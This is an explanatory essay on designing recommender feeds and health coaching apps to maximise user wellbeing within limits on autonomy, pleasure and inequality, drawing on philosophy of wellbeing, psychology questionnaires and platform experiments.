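# Optimising products for user wellbeing within limits on autonomy, pleasure and inequality

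## What does it mean to maximise wellbeing within limits?

Optimising a product for user wellbeing means building its software to raise a measure of how well its users' lives go for them. Most large digital products today instead raise a measure of how much people use them. Theories differ on what wellbeing consists of. Software cannot act on it directly, so a company needs a wellbeing measure, which is a number that stands for wellbeing, such as a survey score or a prediction of one. One proposal is for the company to raise this number as far as it can, provided that users keep control over their own choices, still enjoy the product, and share its benefits without too much inequality.

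The idea applies most readily to social media feeds, which select and order posts from a huge stock, and to health coaching apps, which suggest activities such as a walk, an earlier night or a call to a friend. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (2026), a survey of research on leisure and health, describes a coaching system that draws on sensors, the user's profile and a database of mental health interventions, and includes a chatbot that learns from the user's feedback. A bad suggestion matters more in a coaching app than in a feed, because a dull outing wastes an afternoon and the fare rather than the few seconds spent on a dull post. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) stress in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that users cannot recover this time and money.

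### How a recommender chooses

Both products are recommenders, software that selects and orders the items or suggestions each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then cuts possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A more accurate model scores each candidate, and those with the highest scores go to the top. Many systems finish by comparing the remaining items with one another so that one topic or source does not fill the screen. Facebook's feed follows this outline. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, the shortlist contains about 500 posts, and the predictions behind each score include how likely the user is to scroll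 past.

The scoring step is easiest to see at X, which released the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land, in *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the accompanying documentation, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability a model predicts for each post, including liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

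score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.2. A quarrelsome post with a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report would score 0.45 and rank higher. The weights reflect the designers' judgement about what is worth having. X had published a formula of the same form earlier, when it was called Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this a first for a major social media platform.

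Scores of this kind measure engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour that users produce in normal use of a product and that designers *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Designers at first asked users for ratings, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account by the non-profit Partnership on AI of a workshop it held in September 2020. GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked readers of Usenet discussion forums in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix asked its customers for star ratings. Getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved difficult, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. They use engagement partly for business reasons, but a product with no engagement has no users, whether advertisers, subscribers or donors pay for it, and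 even the BBC relies on engagement.

People do not always do what is good for them. Clickbait is the plainest example, because people click on the headline and are then disappointed by the article. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users shape to their own intentions, cites experiments and observational studies in which engagement-ranked feeds promoted use that people regretted and showed them material they later reported not wanting. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulates a feed that maximises total engagement, and finds that it leads users to consume too much and lowers their welfare. The simulation shows how this harm could arise but does not estimate its size on a real platform.

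Better controls would not close the gap on their own. Workshop participants who run recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two percent of their users adjust a control, so the default objective determines what nearly everyone sees. Companies can change that objective without rebuilding the software. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks some viewers how satisfied they are. Companies can train a model on such answers to predict how other users would respond, then add its predictions to the scoring formula alongside clicks and likes.

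The time scale is more difficult. Most recommenders in use are what Stray and colleagues call "myopic", meaning they predict a user's immediate response to the next batch of items. But wellbeing changes over months or years, and users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in the recommender.

### The proposal in words and in symbols

Among all the ways in which the product could choose what to show, the company should pick the one that gives its users the highest average wellbeing, after ruling out any that leave them too little control, too little enjoyment or too unequal a share of the benefits. In symbols:

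maximise W(π) over all π in Π

subject to A(π) ≥ a, P(π) ≥ p and Q(π) ≤ q

The policy π is a complete rule that turns the software's data about a user into what it shows that user, and Π is the set of policies the company could run. W(π) is the average wellbeing score, (1/n) Σ wᵢ(π), where n is the number of users and wᵢ(π) is user i's score after a fixed period under π. A, P and Q are measured quantities that depend on the policy, while a, p and q are thresholds that people choose in advance and the software may not change.

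| Symbol | What it stands for | Example for a social feed | Example for a coaching app |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Average wellbeing score | Mean life satisfaction after three months | Mean score on a mood and sleep questionnaire |
| A, at least a | Autonomy: users' control over their own choices | Share of users who endorse a summary of their month's use | Share of users who feel free to refuse a suggestion |
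| P, at least p | Pleasure: how enjoyable use is while it lasts | Mean rating at the end of a session | Mean rating during the suggested activity |
| Q, at most q | Inequality in the benefits | Gap in wellbeing gains between the best-served and worst-served fifth of users | Gap in gains between healthy and chronically ill users |

These measures are only examples. The one for autonomy in a feed adapts an idea from *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which suggests showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and asking them, after some reflection, how well it matches their goals.

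Suppose a coaching app has three possible policies, each scored out of ten for wellbeing and autonomy, with an autonomy floor of 6. A strict coach that nags users and locks their phones at night scores 7.4 for wellbeing but 4 for autonomy. A firm coach that users can switch off scores 7.1 for wellbeing and 6.5 for autonomy, and a gentle coach scores 6.8 and 9. If all three meet the other limits, maximising wellbeing within limits means choosing the firm coach. The strict coach has a higher wellbeing score but falls below the autonomy floor, and the gentle coach's higher autonomy score doesn't count in its favour because the firm coach is already above the floor.

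A company could instead include autonomy in the objective as a weighted term, as X does with blocks and reports. A large enough gain in wellbeing would then outweigh any loss of autonomy. A limit prevents this when autonomy would fall below the threshold.

Engagement can diverge from benefit, so it makes sense to aim at benefit. But a wellbeing objective without limits could justify much that users would resent. Users might resent the strict coach even if it made them healthier. A feed might improve its users by serving them worthy material that they dread opening, but it would then lose them. In the simulations of *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, users with a moderate bias towards immediate reward sometimes lost interest and left early when a feed did not optimise for engagement. Average wellbeing can also rise while the product concentrates on people who are easy to help and neglects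 the rest. The limits on autonomy, pleasure and inequality address these three problems respectively.

The limits do not settle every conflict. Stray and colleagues describe a hard case in which a recommender can infer that a user who asks for dieting videos has an eating disorder. Research indicates that these videos lead to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. May the system refuse the request, and must it? The wellbeing objective favours refusing. Whether the autonomy limit allows this depends on where the company sets a, how much one refusal lowers A, and what kind of limit the company had in mind.

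### Two meanings of "constraint"

In engineering, a constraint is a bound on a number. That number is often an average, because developers mostly evaluate recommenders by their average performance across all users, as Stray and colleagues observe. Product teams already use numerical "guardrails". For example, a team that has made a news feed more politically diverse may specify how far later changes may reduce that diversity.

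Philosophers use "constraint" in a stricter sense. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American political philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" for a rule against treating anyone in a certain way, even when breaking the rule would prevent more such treatment elsewhere. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which the goal is to minimise the total number of rights violations. His example is an angry mob that will kill and burn unless an innocent man is punished for the crime that enraged it. If punishing him would reduce the total number of violations, a utilitarianism of rights would favour it, but a side constraint would still forbid it. Nozick's reason was that each person has a separate life, and only one, and that benefits to others do not make up for sacrificing it. He left open whether such a rule may be broken to avert a catastrophe.

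The two senses lead to different conclusions about the same product. Suppose a feed has ten users and must keep their average autonomy at 7 out of 10 or higher. If it manipulates one user, who scores 1, and the other nine score 8, the average is 7.3 and the feed meets the limit. Or suppose a company could mislead a hundred users in an experiment whose results would let it protect ten thousand others from manipulation. The experiment would raise average autonomy, so a bound on the average permits it and may even favour it, but a side constraint against deceiving users rules it out.

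A company could apply the bound to each person, requiring Aᵢ(π) ≥ a for every user i, and so catch the tenth user. Uğurel and Yabe come close to this in a recommender for outings, though with the parts reversed: welfare is the limit, and a conventional engagement-based score is what the system maximises. They define the net benefit of activity k to person i as

Uᵢₖ = Vᵢₖ − Cᵢₖ + εᵢₖ

where V is the value of the activity to that person, C the cost in time and money of getting there and back, and ε whatever the model cannot observe. The system may suggest an activity only if Pr(Uᵢₖ ≥ 0) ≥ α, that is, if the chance that the person ends up no worse off than by staying at home reaches a set level α. It picks the highest-scoring activity that passes, and if none passes it can stay silent. An alternative rule caps expected regret, the amount by which the suggestion falls short of the best activity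 open to that person. The authors tested both rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the suggestion.

Even this per-person protection is weaker than a side constraint. With α at 0.9, the system may still send someone on an outing that has one chance in ten of leaving them worse off. A floor under each user's autonomy score likewise allows a company to deceive a user whose score stays above it. To impose a true side constraint, an engineer would have to remove from Π every policy that deceives anyone before comparing the rest. That requires a way to recognise deception. Any automatic test will make some mistakes, so someone must decide what error rate to accept, which is again a bound on a number.

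Autonomy is the only one of the three limits that reads naturally as a side constraint. Inequality is a property of a whole population of users, so a limit on it has to be a number. Pleasure is also a poor fit, because a company does not wrong anyone just by showing them a dull post. Stray and colleagues come close to Nozick's sense of a side constraint when they remark, in discussing how to combine many people's preferences, that it may be important to encode "rights" that the preferences of others cannot infringe. Most disagreements about the design are ultimately about which kind of limit its makers intend.

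### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines two lines of writing, one of them by people who study recommender systems. In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues collected cases in which companies had changed working systems to promote a particular value, and found a common pattern. Designers identify something they want users to see more or less often, build a classifier to detect it, usually from examples that people have labelled, and then change the ranking accordingly. Two of the cases concern wellbeing. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica matched a mobile health app's suggestions to each user's personality, for instance by recommending social activities to extroverts, and reported a meaningful improvement in wellbeing. Facebook changed its ranking in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for wellbeing, but had published no outcomes when the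 paper appeared.

The paper's main criticism is that this work is reactive. Designers fix one problem at a time and can cause another. For example, switching from counting clicks to counting time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. One possible response is to set an overall objective with explicit limits, because the company must then state beforehand what it will not give up.

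The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues lists wellbeing alongside control, fairness and many other values, and calls long-term wellbeing a major open problem. Designers would have to define it for each context, measure it in a running product and optimise for results months or years away. The survey discusses trade-offs at length but does not offer a general theory for resolving them. Wellbeing is now standard in such lists. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), on how to evaluate recommenders for everyone they affect, names it as one of four themes and defines it as support for users' psychological, emotional and social health.

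The other line concerns the benefits of AI in general and supplies the ranking of goals. *AI Benefits Post 2*, part of Cullen O'Keefe's series of blog posts on how AI laboratories should plan to do good, puts maximising wellbeing first. Its secondary goals include equality, respect for people's autonomy, democratic decision-making and modesty about predicting effects on complex systems. O'Keefe does not name pleasure among them. These secondary goals are not limits in either sense. They carry some weight at every level and can be outweighed by a bigger gain elsewhere, whereas a limit has no weight until a policy reaches it and then cannot be outweighed. O'Keefe says that optimising for several objectives at once is very hard and that he has not come close to solving it. He adds that extra income probably increases wellbeing less the richer a person is, so maximising wellbeing already requires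 some attention to distribution. If the same holds for what a product provides, maximising wellbeing would already achieve part of what the inequality limit is meant to achieve.

In *AI Benefits Post 1*, O'Keefe concentrates on benefits that markets would probably not provide by default. A feed that maximises wellbeing may well be one of them. In the simulations in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, the feed that maximised engagement was best for the platform, but a different feed was best for the people reading it.

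## What should the wellbeing objective count?

A company cannot maximise W until it has decided what W should measure. That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers have disputed since ancient Greece. They distinguish what is good for someone in itself from what is useful only as a means, such as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual accounts of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, each of which would lead to a different product.

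### Hedonism

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Pleasure here means any enjoyable experience, including solving a puzzle, helping a friend or eating a good meal. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, valued each experience by its intensity and duration. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it.

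A hedonist coaching app would suggest whatever adds most to the user's enjoyment over the years, including a dull run if it lifts her mood for the rest of the day. A hedonist feed would rank posts by their predicted effect on her mood during and after the session. It would favour jokes and friends' good news over distressing reports that she can do nothing about. It could also fill her comments with bots posing as admirers, since her pleasure would count in full if she never found out.

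The best-known objection to counting only pleasure is Nozick's "experience machine". He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great poem or being loved, without their knowing it was artificial. If only pleasure matters, they should plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of people refused in one study and 71% in another. For decades, many philosophers considered the objection decisive.

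Later experiments weakened the argument. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave, only 13% chose reality, although his sample was small. In *REALITY DOESN’T MATTER*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that status quo bias (a preference for things as they are) and risk aversion may influence these answers. When Dan Weijers, who ran the study with the 84% result, asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, 55% chose the machine. He also found that about a third of those who refused the original offer had ignored its terms, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

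Roger Crisp's version of the thought experiment avoids the status quo problem. He compares two lives that feel exactly alike, one with a real novel, real discoveries and real love, and one in which these are simulated. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, which many people cannot believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real life does more for other people, and that this moral difference distorts judgements about which life is better for the person living it. Crisp's version of the objection is the one a company should worry about, and the automated admirers are a small example of it. Hedonism is still a serious theory, but basing a whole product on it is risky.

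### Desire theories

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. This explains why someone who wants to write a great novel might refuse the machine, which supplies only the feeling of having written one. Desire theories also let each person settle what is good for her. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls desire theory perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its dominance to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people's choices seemed to reveal.

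A feed ranked by engagement applies the theory crudely, treating every click as evidence of what the user wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a system with access only to these "revealed" preferences may serve people's short-term goals at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* reports the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view that genuine attraction contributes to wellbeing, while a mere disposition to behave in some way does not. If he is right, the fact that a user stops scrolling at a video of a car crash does not show that the video is good for them. A better feed based on the theory would ask users what they want from it. A coaching app would start from the user's own aim, such as running a marathon, and suggest the next step.

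But desires can be ill-informed. The Stanford article describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who may stay or leave to work as a cook or gardener. He has no idea what either job is like, so he stays, though he might have had a better life outside. A related problem is adaptive preferences, which people form by scaling down their wants to fit what they can get. An isolated man who tells his coaching app that he wants no company may have given up hope of finding any. An app that satisfied this desire would leave him isolated.

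One remedy is to count only the desires that a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. No company can observe those desires, and satisfying them may still not make her better off. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that a life spent counting grass would be best for her. Others conclude that satisfying a desire is not always a benefit.

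Products complicate matters further by changing what people want. Derek Parfit imagined a free and unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, which the next dose always satisfies. A simple count of satisfied desires favours taking it. It would also favour a feed that makes users crave news of a celebrity quarrel and then supplies it daily. Giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict, avoids this result. But a company would still struggle to tell whether its users were better off or had merely adapted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a study in which people using deliberately degraded versions of a search system succeeded as often as people using the original, because they had learned to work around the faults.

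### Objective list theories

Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists often include friendship, knowledge and achievement, along with pleasure and sometimes autonomy. They can argue that people usually want to write a great novel because they think it is worth writing, so its worth doesn't come from their wanting it. An objective list can also explain why real friends are better than simulated ones, and what is missing from the life of someone who only wants to count blades of grass.

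A coaching app built on a list of goods would identify the good a user most lacked, and might suggest an evening class to someone who had stopped learning. A feed built on the same list would include informative posts and news of close friends, even when a stranger's joke would be more fun.

The usual objection to objective list theories is that they are élitist, because someone else decides what is good for you. On such a theory, as *AI Wellbeing* puts it, something on the list could contribute to your wellbeing even if it left you "utterly cold". But a contented hermit may not gain anything from friends he never wanted. Some theorists accept that the theory is élitist but reply that it could still be true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which a listed good benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. The hybrid suits a coaching app well, since the app could suggest calling an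 old friend and count the call as a benefit only if the user was glad to have made it.

### How far the theories agree in practice

Some utilitarians argue that the choice between theories of wellbeing makes little practical difference, because people tend to want what is worthwhile and to enjoy getting it. This is true of many suggestions a product might make. If a lonely user wants company, a walk with an old friend is pleasant, gives her what she wants and strengthens a friendship.

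The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI practitioners, takes a similar approach. It does not settle which theory of wellbeing is right, but it finds agreement that good relationships, meaningful work, personal growth and positive emotions all matter, and treats this as enough to start building. The essay also claims that human benefit must ultimately lie in lived experience. That claim is not neutral between the theories, because the experience machine thought experiment was designed to challenge it.

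Other cases divide the theories:

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching app: a user is miserable writing a novel that she longs to finish | Suggest an easier hobby | Suggest an hour's writing | Suggest an hour's writing, as an achievement |
| Coaching app: a contented user has no friends and wants none | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Suggest joining a club |
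| Feed: a user closely follows a war in his home country, and the reports upset him | Show fewer reports | Show the reports | Show the reports, for knowledge |
| Feed: a user's weak essay attracts both flattery and fair criticism | Show the flattery | Show whichever she wants | Show the criticism |

The last case reflects a worry that users may prefer flattery to truth. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from several AI companies, raises this worry.

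Theories of wellbeing may conflict on only a small share of recommendations, but those conflicts matter more for software than for a friend giving advice. A feed picks a few posts out of thousands, and the posts that score highest for mood may have little other value. The theories' agreement in practice also depends on people wanting what is worthwhile, and a feed helps to shape what they want. A company can launch a coaching app without deciding which theory is right, because its first suggestions about sleep, exercise and friends would be much the same under any of them. It has less reason to assume that the theories agree once the software has spent a year learning which suggestions raise the score.

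### What psychologists measure

In practice a product would borrow its wellbeing measure from psychology. It could measure momentary affect, which is how good or bad people feel at a given time, or life satisfaction, which is their overall judgement of their lives. In *Designing a dashboard for wellbeing data*, Groenendijk (2022) summarises Ed Diener's model of "subjective wellbeing" as a combination of life satisfaction, the presence of positive emotions and the absence of negative ones. In *Aligning Daily Activities with Personality*, Khwaja, Ferrer and colleagues (2019) chose a similar target, happiness plus life satisfaction, for a system that recommends daily activities.

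A third option is a eudaimonic scale, named after the Greek word for a flourishing life. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists the six components of the psychologist Carol Ryff's scale as purpose in life, personal growth, self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy and environmental mastery (the ability to manage one's surroundings and daily affairs).

These constructs can conflict. A medical student in her exam term might feel anxious most of the day but be fairly satisfied with her life and have a strong sense of purpose. An app that maximised her momentary affect might recommend studying less, while one that used Ryff's scale might help her carry on.

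Affect fits hedonism closely, and Ryff's scale resembles an objective list. Life satisfaction is harder to place. It is close to a desire theory because each person applies her own standards, but those standards can be as adaptive as any other preference. The orphan in the monastery might give his life the highest rating. A company that chose life satisfaction because it seemed neutral would still be relying on what its users had learned to expect.

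### Why health is not enough

Coaching apps often aim to improve health, because they can record sleep, steps and blood pressure without asking the user anything. Health is one part of wellbeing, or a means to it, and a person can become healthier while losing other things that matter to her.

A hypothetical retired violinist, aged 79 with high blood pressure, follows her app's advice exactly. She goes to bed at ten, so she has to leave a string quartet that rehearses late, and she gives up the wine and cheese that followed. After a year she walks further, sleeps better and can expect to live longer, but she says it has been the worst year of her retirement. If the objective were health, the app would have succeeded. A hedonist would ask how she had felt from day to day, and an objective list theorist would weigh her better health against the lost friendships and music. For a desire theorist,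 the most important question would be which of these she had wanted more.

She could be mistaken, because the early nights may have saved her from a stroke without her ever knowing it. People also often accept discomfort now for later health, as they do at the dentist's. But extra years do not automatically make a life better. The Stanford article illustrates this with a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can last as long as you like. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

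The evidence also suggests that health is a weak stand-in for wellbeing, even towards the end of life, when one would expect the two to be closely linked. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a 2017 study of people at that stage, in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing. Curing an illness could still do a lot for the person who has it, but a company that knew only how ill its older users were would know little about how well they thought their lives were going.

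### Counting pleasure and autonomy twice

If pleasure or autonomy is part of wellbeing, the design includes it in both the objective and a limit. This overlap is hard to avoid because, as Stray and colleagues note, wellbeing encompasses many of the other values a recommender might serve.

The three coaches described earlier show why this might be a mistake. Suppose the company's wellbeing score covered only mood and sleep, and the company now adds autonomy with a weight of either 10% or 20%.

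| Coach | Mood and sleep | Autonomy | Score with autonomy at 10% | Score with autonomy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.4 | 4 | 7.06 | 6.72 |
| Firm | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.04 | 6.98 |
| Gentle | 6.8 | 9 | 7.02 | 7.24 |

When autonomy has a weight of 20%, the gentle coach scores highest and the autonomy floor of 6 makes no difference. At 10% the strict coach would score highest, but the floor excludes it, so the company must choose the firm coach, which is slightly worse by the company's own measure of wellbeing. A floor can never raise the best available score, because it only removes options. If the score already gives autonomy its proper weight, a floor therefore either does nothing or makes users worse off. If the weight is too low, the company should raise it instead of adding a floor.

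One reply is that a floor stops the company from trading one part of wellbeing for another. Ruan and colleagues call for "non-compensatory" safeguards, which prevent gains in one area from hiding serious losses elsewhere. Their own formula for flourishing is a weighted sum of six dimensions, which allows such trades, so the protection has to come from outside the formula. A different formula could provide some of that protection. They cite a benchmark for AI models that uses a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same ordinary average as 5 and 5, but their geometric mean is 3 instead of 5. A company that thinks severe losses of autonomy are especially bad for people could build that judgement into W. A floor would then be a convenience, because it is still easier to explain and check.

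Another reply is that the floor hedges against choosing the wrong theory. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so between two lives that feel the same it makes sense to choose the one that rival theories also favour. An autonomy floor goes further, because it can require giving up some pleasure. Suppose the company is unsure whether to ignore autonomy or give it a weight of 20%, and it averages the two scores, weighted by how likely it thinks each is to be right. The strict coach comes first if the 20% version has less than about a 54% chance of being right, and the gentle coach comes first above that, so the firm coach, which the floor selects, never comes first. Averaging in this way is another way of setting a weight. Hedging supports a floor only if the company cares more about avoiding a very bad result on any plausible theory than about doing best on average.

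The most convincing reply, at least for autonomy, is that the limit expresses a right. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would certainly help, and nobody thinks this counts the benefit of consent twice, because the requirement concerns what the surgeon may do rather than what would be best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, because they see it as a domain in which people "author their own lives". On this view, autonomy can be both part of the wellbeing objective and a limit on pursuing it, but the limit has to apply to each user, because a limit on average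 autonomy would not protect each person's right.

The pleasure floor needs a different defence, since nobody has a right to be entertained by a coaching app. It overlaps less with a hedonist objective than it seems to, because it concerns only how enjoyable the product is to use, whereas the objective would cover the user's whole life, of which using the app is a tiny part. If the company's objective is hedonist, a tedious app that makes the rest of the day happier is a good one, and a pleasure floor that rules it out makes users worse off. The floor is more useful when the objective is life satisfaction or a list of goods, because it then guards against neglecting how people feel.

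## Can a product measure its effect on its users' wellbeing?

A company that has settled on a theory of wellbeing still has to find out whether a given policy makes its users' lives go better. A recommender must choose each batch of posts in a fraction of a second, long before anyone could know how they affect users' wellbeing, so the company has to rely on proxies. It might start from a validated questionnaire, one that researchers have checked against other measures of the same thing. It could then shorten this to a question or two inside the app, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and treat results from the first few weeks as a sign of results months later. Each step makes the signal easier or faster to collect but can lose part of what the questionnaire measured. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (Van der Maden,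 Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) lists several of these steps among the main difficulties of designing AI for wellbeing.

### Questionnaires

To measure life satisfaction, psychologists often use the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements, including "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The total runs from 5 to 35. National surveys often use a single question with answers from 0 to 10.

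People completing the World Health Organization-Five Well-Being Index (WHO-5) report how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woken up rested, and had days containing things that interested them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score out of 100. Someone who answers "more than half of the time" (3 points) to all five scores 60.

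People's answers to wellbeing surveys depend partly on their mood at the time. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people rated their lives higher when an interviewer phoned on a sunny day, although later and larger studies have mostly found weaker effects of mood, or none. A randomised test spreads differences in mood, and in how people use rating scales, evenly across both groups, so they add noise to the comparison without biasing it. But the product itself can also affect mood. A feed that shows its survey just after a run of funny videos could raise its users' scores without changing anything else in their lives.

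Non-response is harder to deal with. Suppose that 80 of a feed's 100 users score 70 on the WHO-5 and the other 20 score 40, for an average of 64. If two of the unhappy users stop answering, the average rises to about 64.5, although nobody is better off. This rise is 0.04 standard deviations (SD), where the SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. Real changes to a feed seldom have a larger effect. Comparing each person's later score with their own earlier one would remove the error here, because the two who stopped answering would drop out of both averages. It would not help if people had stopped answering because the new feed made them miserable.

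### Short surveys inside the app

Few users will fill in a questionnaire every week, so companies ask one or two questions in the product itself. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the practice. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Much of its evidence comes from participants' reports of private experiments, supported where possible by published studies and leaked Facebook documents.

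A platform can use item-level surveys, which ask questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time, or user-level surveys, which ask about someone's overall experience or attitudes. It can show either kind to a random sample of users. This is an advantage over engagement data, most of which comes from a small and very active minority. However, the users who choose to answer are still not a random sample.

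Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Several participants had often seen answers change when a survey replaced "Does this post make you angry?" with a question about whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales almost everyone chooses 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen that way may help to demote bad posts, but it doesn't measure how users' lives are going. Even an honest answer about one post reveals little about wellbeing, since a post can be worth a minute of someone's time without having any lasting effect on their life.

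The workshop concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding other signals can retain more of them. The authors think the most promising near-term additions are item-level surveys and better quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is viewing it, for example as clickbait. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although the authors knew of no clear public evidence for this. They also found little public information about using user-level surveys to steer a feed towards wellbeing.

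### Predicting the missing answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models to predict how users they had not surveyed would answer questions about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, and that it could do better in certain cases.

A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If the company promotes posts whose predicted ratings are two standard deviations above average, their actual ratings will be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average (0.2 × 2). A feed that ranks billions of posts can still benefit from a signal this weak. But the model's accuracy varies by topic and user, so some people will benefit much less than others.

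Predicting wellbeing itself from logs of behaviour is harder. *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021), a study of behaviour during the pandemic, reviews attempts to detect depression from online activity, with inconsistent results. One team found that sudden increases in Facebook posting were linked to symptoms of depression, while another found no significant link between depression and how often people tweeted. People who spent more hours on Instagram had more symptoms, but only if they followed many strangers.

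Usage logs are a poor way to tell which users have a problem, even when the problem is closely tied to the product. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who felt that Facebook was causing problems in their lives responded to a larger share of their notifications than other users did, but by only 0.18 SD. If both groups' response rates follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would have a higher rate than a random person from the second about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

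A model can also predict wellbeing accurately and still be useless for choosing what to show. Suppose a coaching app's model predicts higher WHO-5 scores for users who walk more. Part of the reason may be that illness both keeps people at home and makes them unhappy. Persuading an ill user to walk further would then raise her predicted score more than her wellbeing. To choose between two suggestions, the company needs to know how each would affect the same person. Differences between people are a poor guide to that, and an experiment is the most reliable way to find out.

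### Early results in place of late ones

To avoid waiting months for each result, a company can use a surrogate, which is an early outcome that stands in for a later one. Let S be a user's answers to short surveys in the first two weeks, and Y her life satisfaction after six months. From past data the company estimates h(s), the average value of Y among users whose early answers were s. It then runs a new policy and the old one for two weeks each, on separate groups, and calculates

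estimated effect on Y = average of h(S) under the new policy − average of h(S) under the old policy

The estimate is right only if the policy affects later wellbeing entirely through S, and if early answers are followed by the same later outcomes under the new policy as in the past. If people enjoy a feed every evening but it slowly crowds out their friendships, the early answers won't show the harm.

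The early effect of a product change can be the opposite of its later effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook used fewer quality terms in the ranking formula for a random group of users, who therefore saw more clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. In both cases a company that stopped at the early result would have made the wrong choice, even by its own commercial standards. A company could easily miss a similar reversal in wellbeing, because wellbeing data are much sparser than the usage data that platforms record for every user every day.

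### How much do products change wellbeing?

Participants at the workshop agreed that changes in ranking can alter what people report seeing, such as nudity or bullying, but rarely change broad measures like wellbeing and polarisation. Effects on these are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", its proxy for wellbeing. According to a leaked document from 2018, it surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those with the new ranking to a group held back from it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

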